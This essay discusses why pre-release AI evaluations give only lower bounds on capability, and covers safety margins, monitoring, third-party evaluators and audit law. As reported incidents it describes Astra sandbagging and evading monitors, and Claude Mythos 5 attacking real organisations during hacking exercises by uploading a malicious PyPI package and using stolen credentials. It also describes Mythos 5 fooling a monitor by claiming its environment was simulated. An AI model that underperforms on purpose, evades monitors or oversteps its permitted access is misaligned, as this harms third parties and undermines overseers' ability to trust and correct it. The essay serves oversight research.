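A model could also do badly on purpose so that its developer underestimates it, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results show that Astra can underperform in secret, but they don't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra respects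 its limits better than Sol. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in those tests for that reason.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude from problems like these that an evaluation can give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether the model can do more than their tests showed. Breaking a dangerous task into component skills doesn't solve the problem, because a model that lacks one of the skills might learn it from material in its prompt.

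Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only everything attackers could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. If the evaluators are better at this than the attackers and still find no way to cause harm, the developer has good reason to think the attackers won't find one either.

Evaluators can have advantages over attackers. They may have a version of the model without safety training, or be able to train it specifically for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them. Evaluators are also much more likely to outperform amateurs than to outperform a government's experts. Model M's developer is worried about people with only basic scientific training, so its case is one of the easier ones, as long as it keeps the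 weights secure. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to bring out the models' full capabilities.

They are more pessimistic about harm that a model might cause by itself. A misaligned model might use its abilities better than evaluators can elicit them, and safety also depends on what the model is inclined to do. A honeypot like the one OpenAI set for Astra can catch a model misbehaving, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the trap. Developers can sometimes defeat sandbagging by training a model on examples of the task, but not for skills no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

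A developer could reply that it needs good evidence rather than proof. A rule-out test, for instance, doesn't have to find the upper limit of a model's ability. If a model fails tasks far easier than the dangerous one, the developer only has to argue that better elicitation wouldn't close the whole gap. This argument is sound, and Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they deny that evaluations provide strong evidence that a capability is absent. If the same evaluators have found the skill in similar models using the same methods, their failure to find it in this one is fairly strong evidence. But the argument only works if the model fails the easier tasks, and the leading models now pass many of the easier biology and hacking tests.

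Safety margins allow for later gains from better elicitation, but only if those gains are about as large as the developer expects. Model M's developer considered a margin of 15 points, whereas the Naptime tools added 66 points on a single attempt. Margins are also supposed to give developers time to act, because warning signs should appear well before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap might be too short for a scheduled test to fall within it. The warning sign and the danger might also arrive together, perhaps because one improvement in training produced both. They still recommend cautious limits, with a commitment to stop development when a model reaches one. They accept that margins reduce risk but don't think a margin guarantees that a model within it is safe.

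Monitoring covers actual use, including uses that no evaluator imagined. However, a developer can monitor only the copies it runs or controls, so monitoring doesn't help much with a model that anyone can download. It may also detect harm only after the harm has started. A capable model may be able to get around monitoring, as Astra sometimes did when OpenAI asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

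The International AI Safety Report supports Barnett and Thiergart's central point that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It recommends several layers of safeguards so that a failure in one doesn't lead directly to harm. Barnett and Thiergart would probably agree with most of this, since they also want monitoring and layered security. They disagree with many developers about how much safety decisions should rely on test results. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), argued that regulators should require developers to state and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, and that development should stop if a developer can't.

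### What earlier reports had missed by the summer of 2026

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Models covered | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
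| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Current models, including an unreleased one called Model 2 | Low |

Between the last two ratings, Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises and left internet access on by mistake, although the models were told in their instructions that they had none. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

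Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the risk rating. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The incidents therefore mainly reduced Anthropic's confidence in its evidence.

The earlier ratings were about catastrophes, and nothing catastrophic happened, so the incidents didn't strictly prove them wrong. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. But the ratings also relied on Anthropic knowing how its models behave, and the incidents exposed several gaps in that knowledge.

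Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. Its pre-release audits therefore did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The runs in the incidents also involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover runs with thousands of steps.

Anthropic hadn't looked closely at the evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had expanded its monitoring of staff use but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. One incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, before Anthropic rated that model's risk as very low. Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed the transcripts. The office of US Rep. Casar complained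 in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents known at that point. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Measurement noise also played a part. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure rather than break rules. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It later tested for "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises averaged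 2.8. The small difference in the earlier tests was probably real, and those tests hadn't measured the behaviour that later caused trouble.

The incidents also show how monitoring can fail. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, when run on the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents.

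Anthropic had given some warning of problems like these. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and added that the company's standard of rigour would be insufficient for much more capable models. METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the dangers of automating research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk.

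Anthropic has since recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem better, but it is hard to say by how much, because they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. As with AISI's simulations of Astra, the results may not carry over to real targets.

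### Who vouches for the results

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from Anthropic. Developers know their models best, and thezvi gives Anthropic credit for disclosing a lot of alarming information that it could have kept to itself. But a reader can't tell what a developer has left out or failed to look for. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, describing the usual arrangement: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

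Outside evaluators can check a developer's results, repeat the work with independent methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. These are the three purposes that the Frontier Model Forum lists for third-party assessments. They are useful only if the evaluators are free to report bad news, which is the concern of the AEF-1 standard, drawn up by members of a group called the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the standard:

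- It asks for versions of the model with and without safeguards, and says so publicly if its access was inadequate.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding it receives.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but not unfavourable findings.
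- If it removes anything, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

A reader who knows that an evaluator followed these rules has good reason to think the developer didn't control the findings. But following the rules doesn't show that the tests were demanding enough or that a particular result means the model is safe.

It is also hard for an evaluator to be independent when only the developer can provide the model. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but the companies it assesses still give it access to models and credits for running them. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could presumably offer less access next time.

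Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, could see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to having them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. METR's investigation of the summer's incidents suggests what this could involve. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks, whereas SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are also allowed to share confidential information with METR.

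An evaluator who worked with the company's staff every day might have noticed that hardly anyone was reading the evaluation transcripts, whereas an outsider with a week's access to the model could not have. But such evaluators may become too sympathetic to the staff, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Review can also be optional in practice. Since April, a trust that helps oversee Anthropic has had the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it didn't use this power for the August report.

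An Illinois act signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The act also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York don't require such audits.

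### Auditing a procedure and approving a product

Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with SB 315, which requires each developer, among other things, to publish a framework covering how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it uses outside evaluations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their procedures to asking them to show that the procedures work as intended.

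The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the failure earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Even a perfect set of capability scores and jailbreak tests wouldn't have revealed it, because the filters were not running on those chats. An auditor who compared the company's stated safeguards with its records might well have found it.

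A developer can follow its procedures exactly and still release a dangerous model, because the procedures may include weak tests or thresholds that are too high. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and the outcomes it produces.

Drug regulators examine both how a medicine is made and whether it works. In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors check that factories follow the rules for making medicines. A clean inspection is good evidence that the pills contain what the label says, but it doesn't show that they help anyone. To get a new drug approved, the company must also show in controlled trials that the drug works for a stated use, and the FDA must judge that the benefits outweigh the risks.

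Even this approval doesn't guarantee safety. It covers particular uses and doses, and a trial with 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

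Certifying an AI model in the same way would be harder. A drug trial can measure the outcome that matters in patients much like those who will take the drug, but Model M's developer can't let people try to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. Unlike a drug's formula, a model can change after approval, and it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Drug regulators also have an established way of weighing benefits against risks, while AI developers mostly set their own thresholds.

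From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could certify that Model M's developer ran the tests it promised and applied the thresholds it set beforehand. A certificate for the model itself would have to claim much less than that the model is safe. It could state that on a given date, a given version with given safeguards withstood 300 attempts by testers of a given skill. Like an FDA approval, it would cover only the stated conditions, and it should lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, or when someone publishes a working jailbreak.
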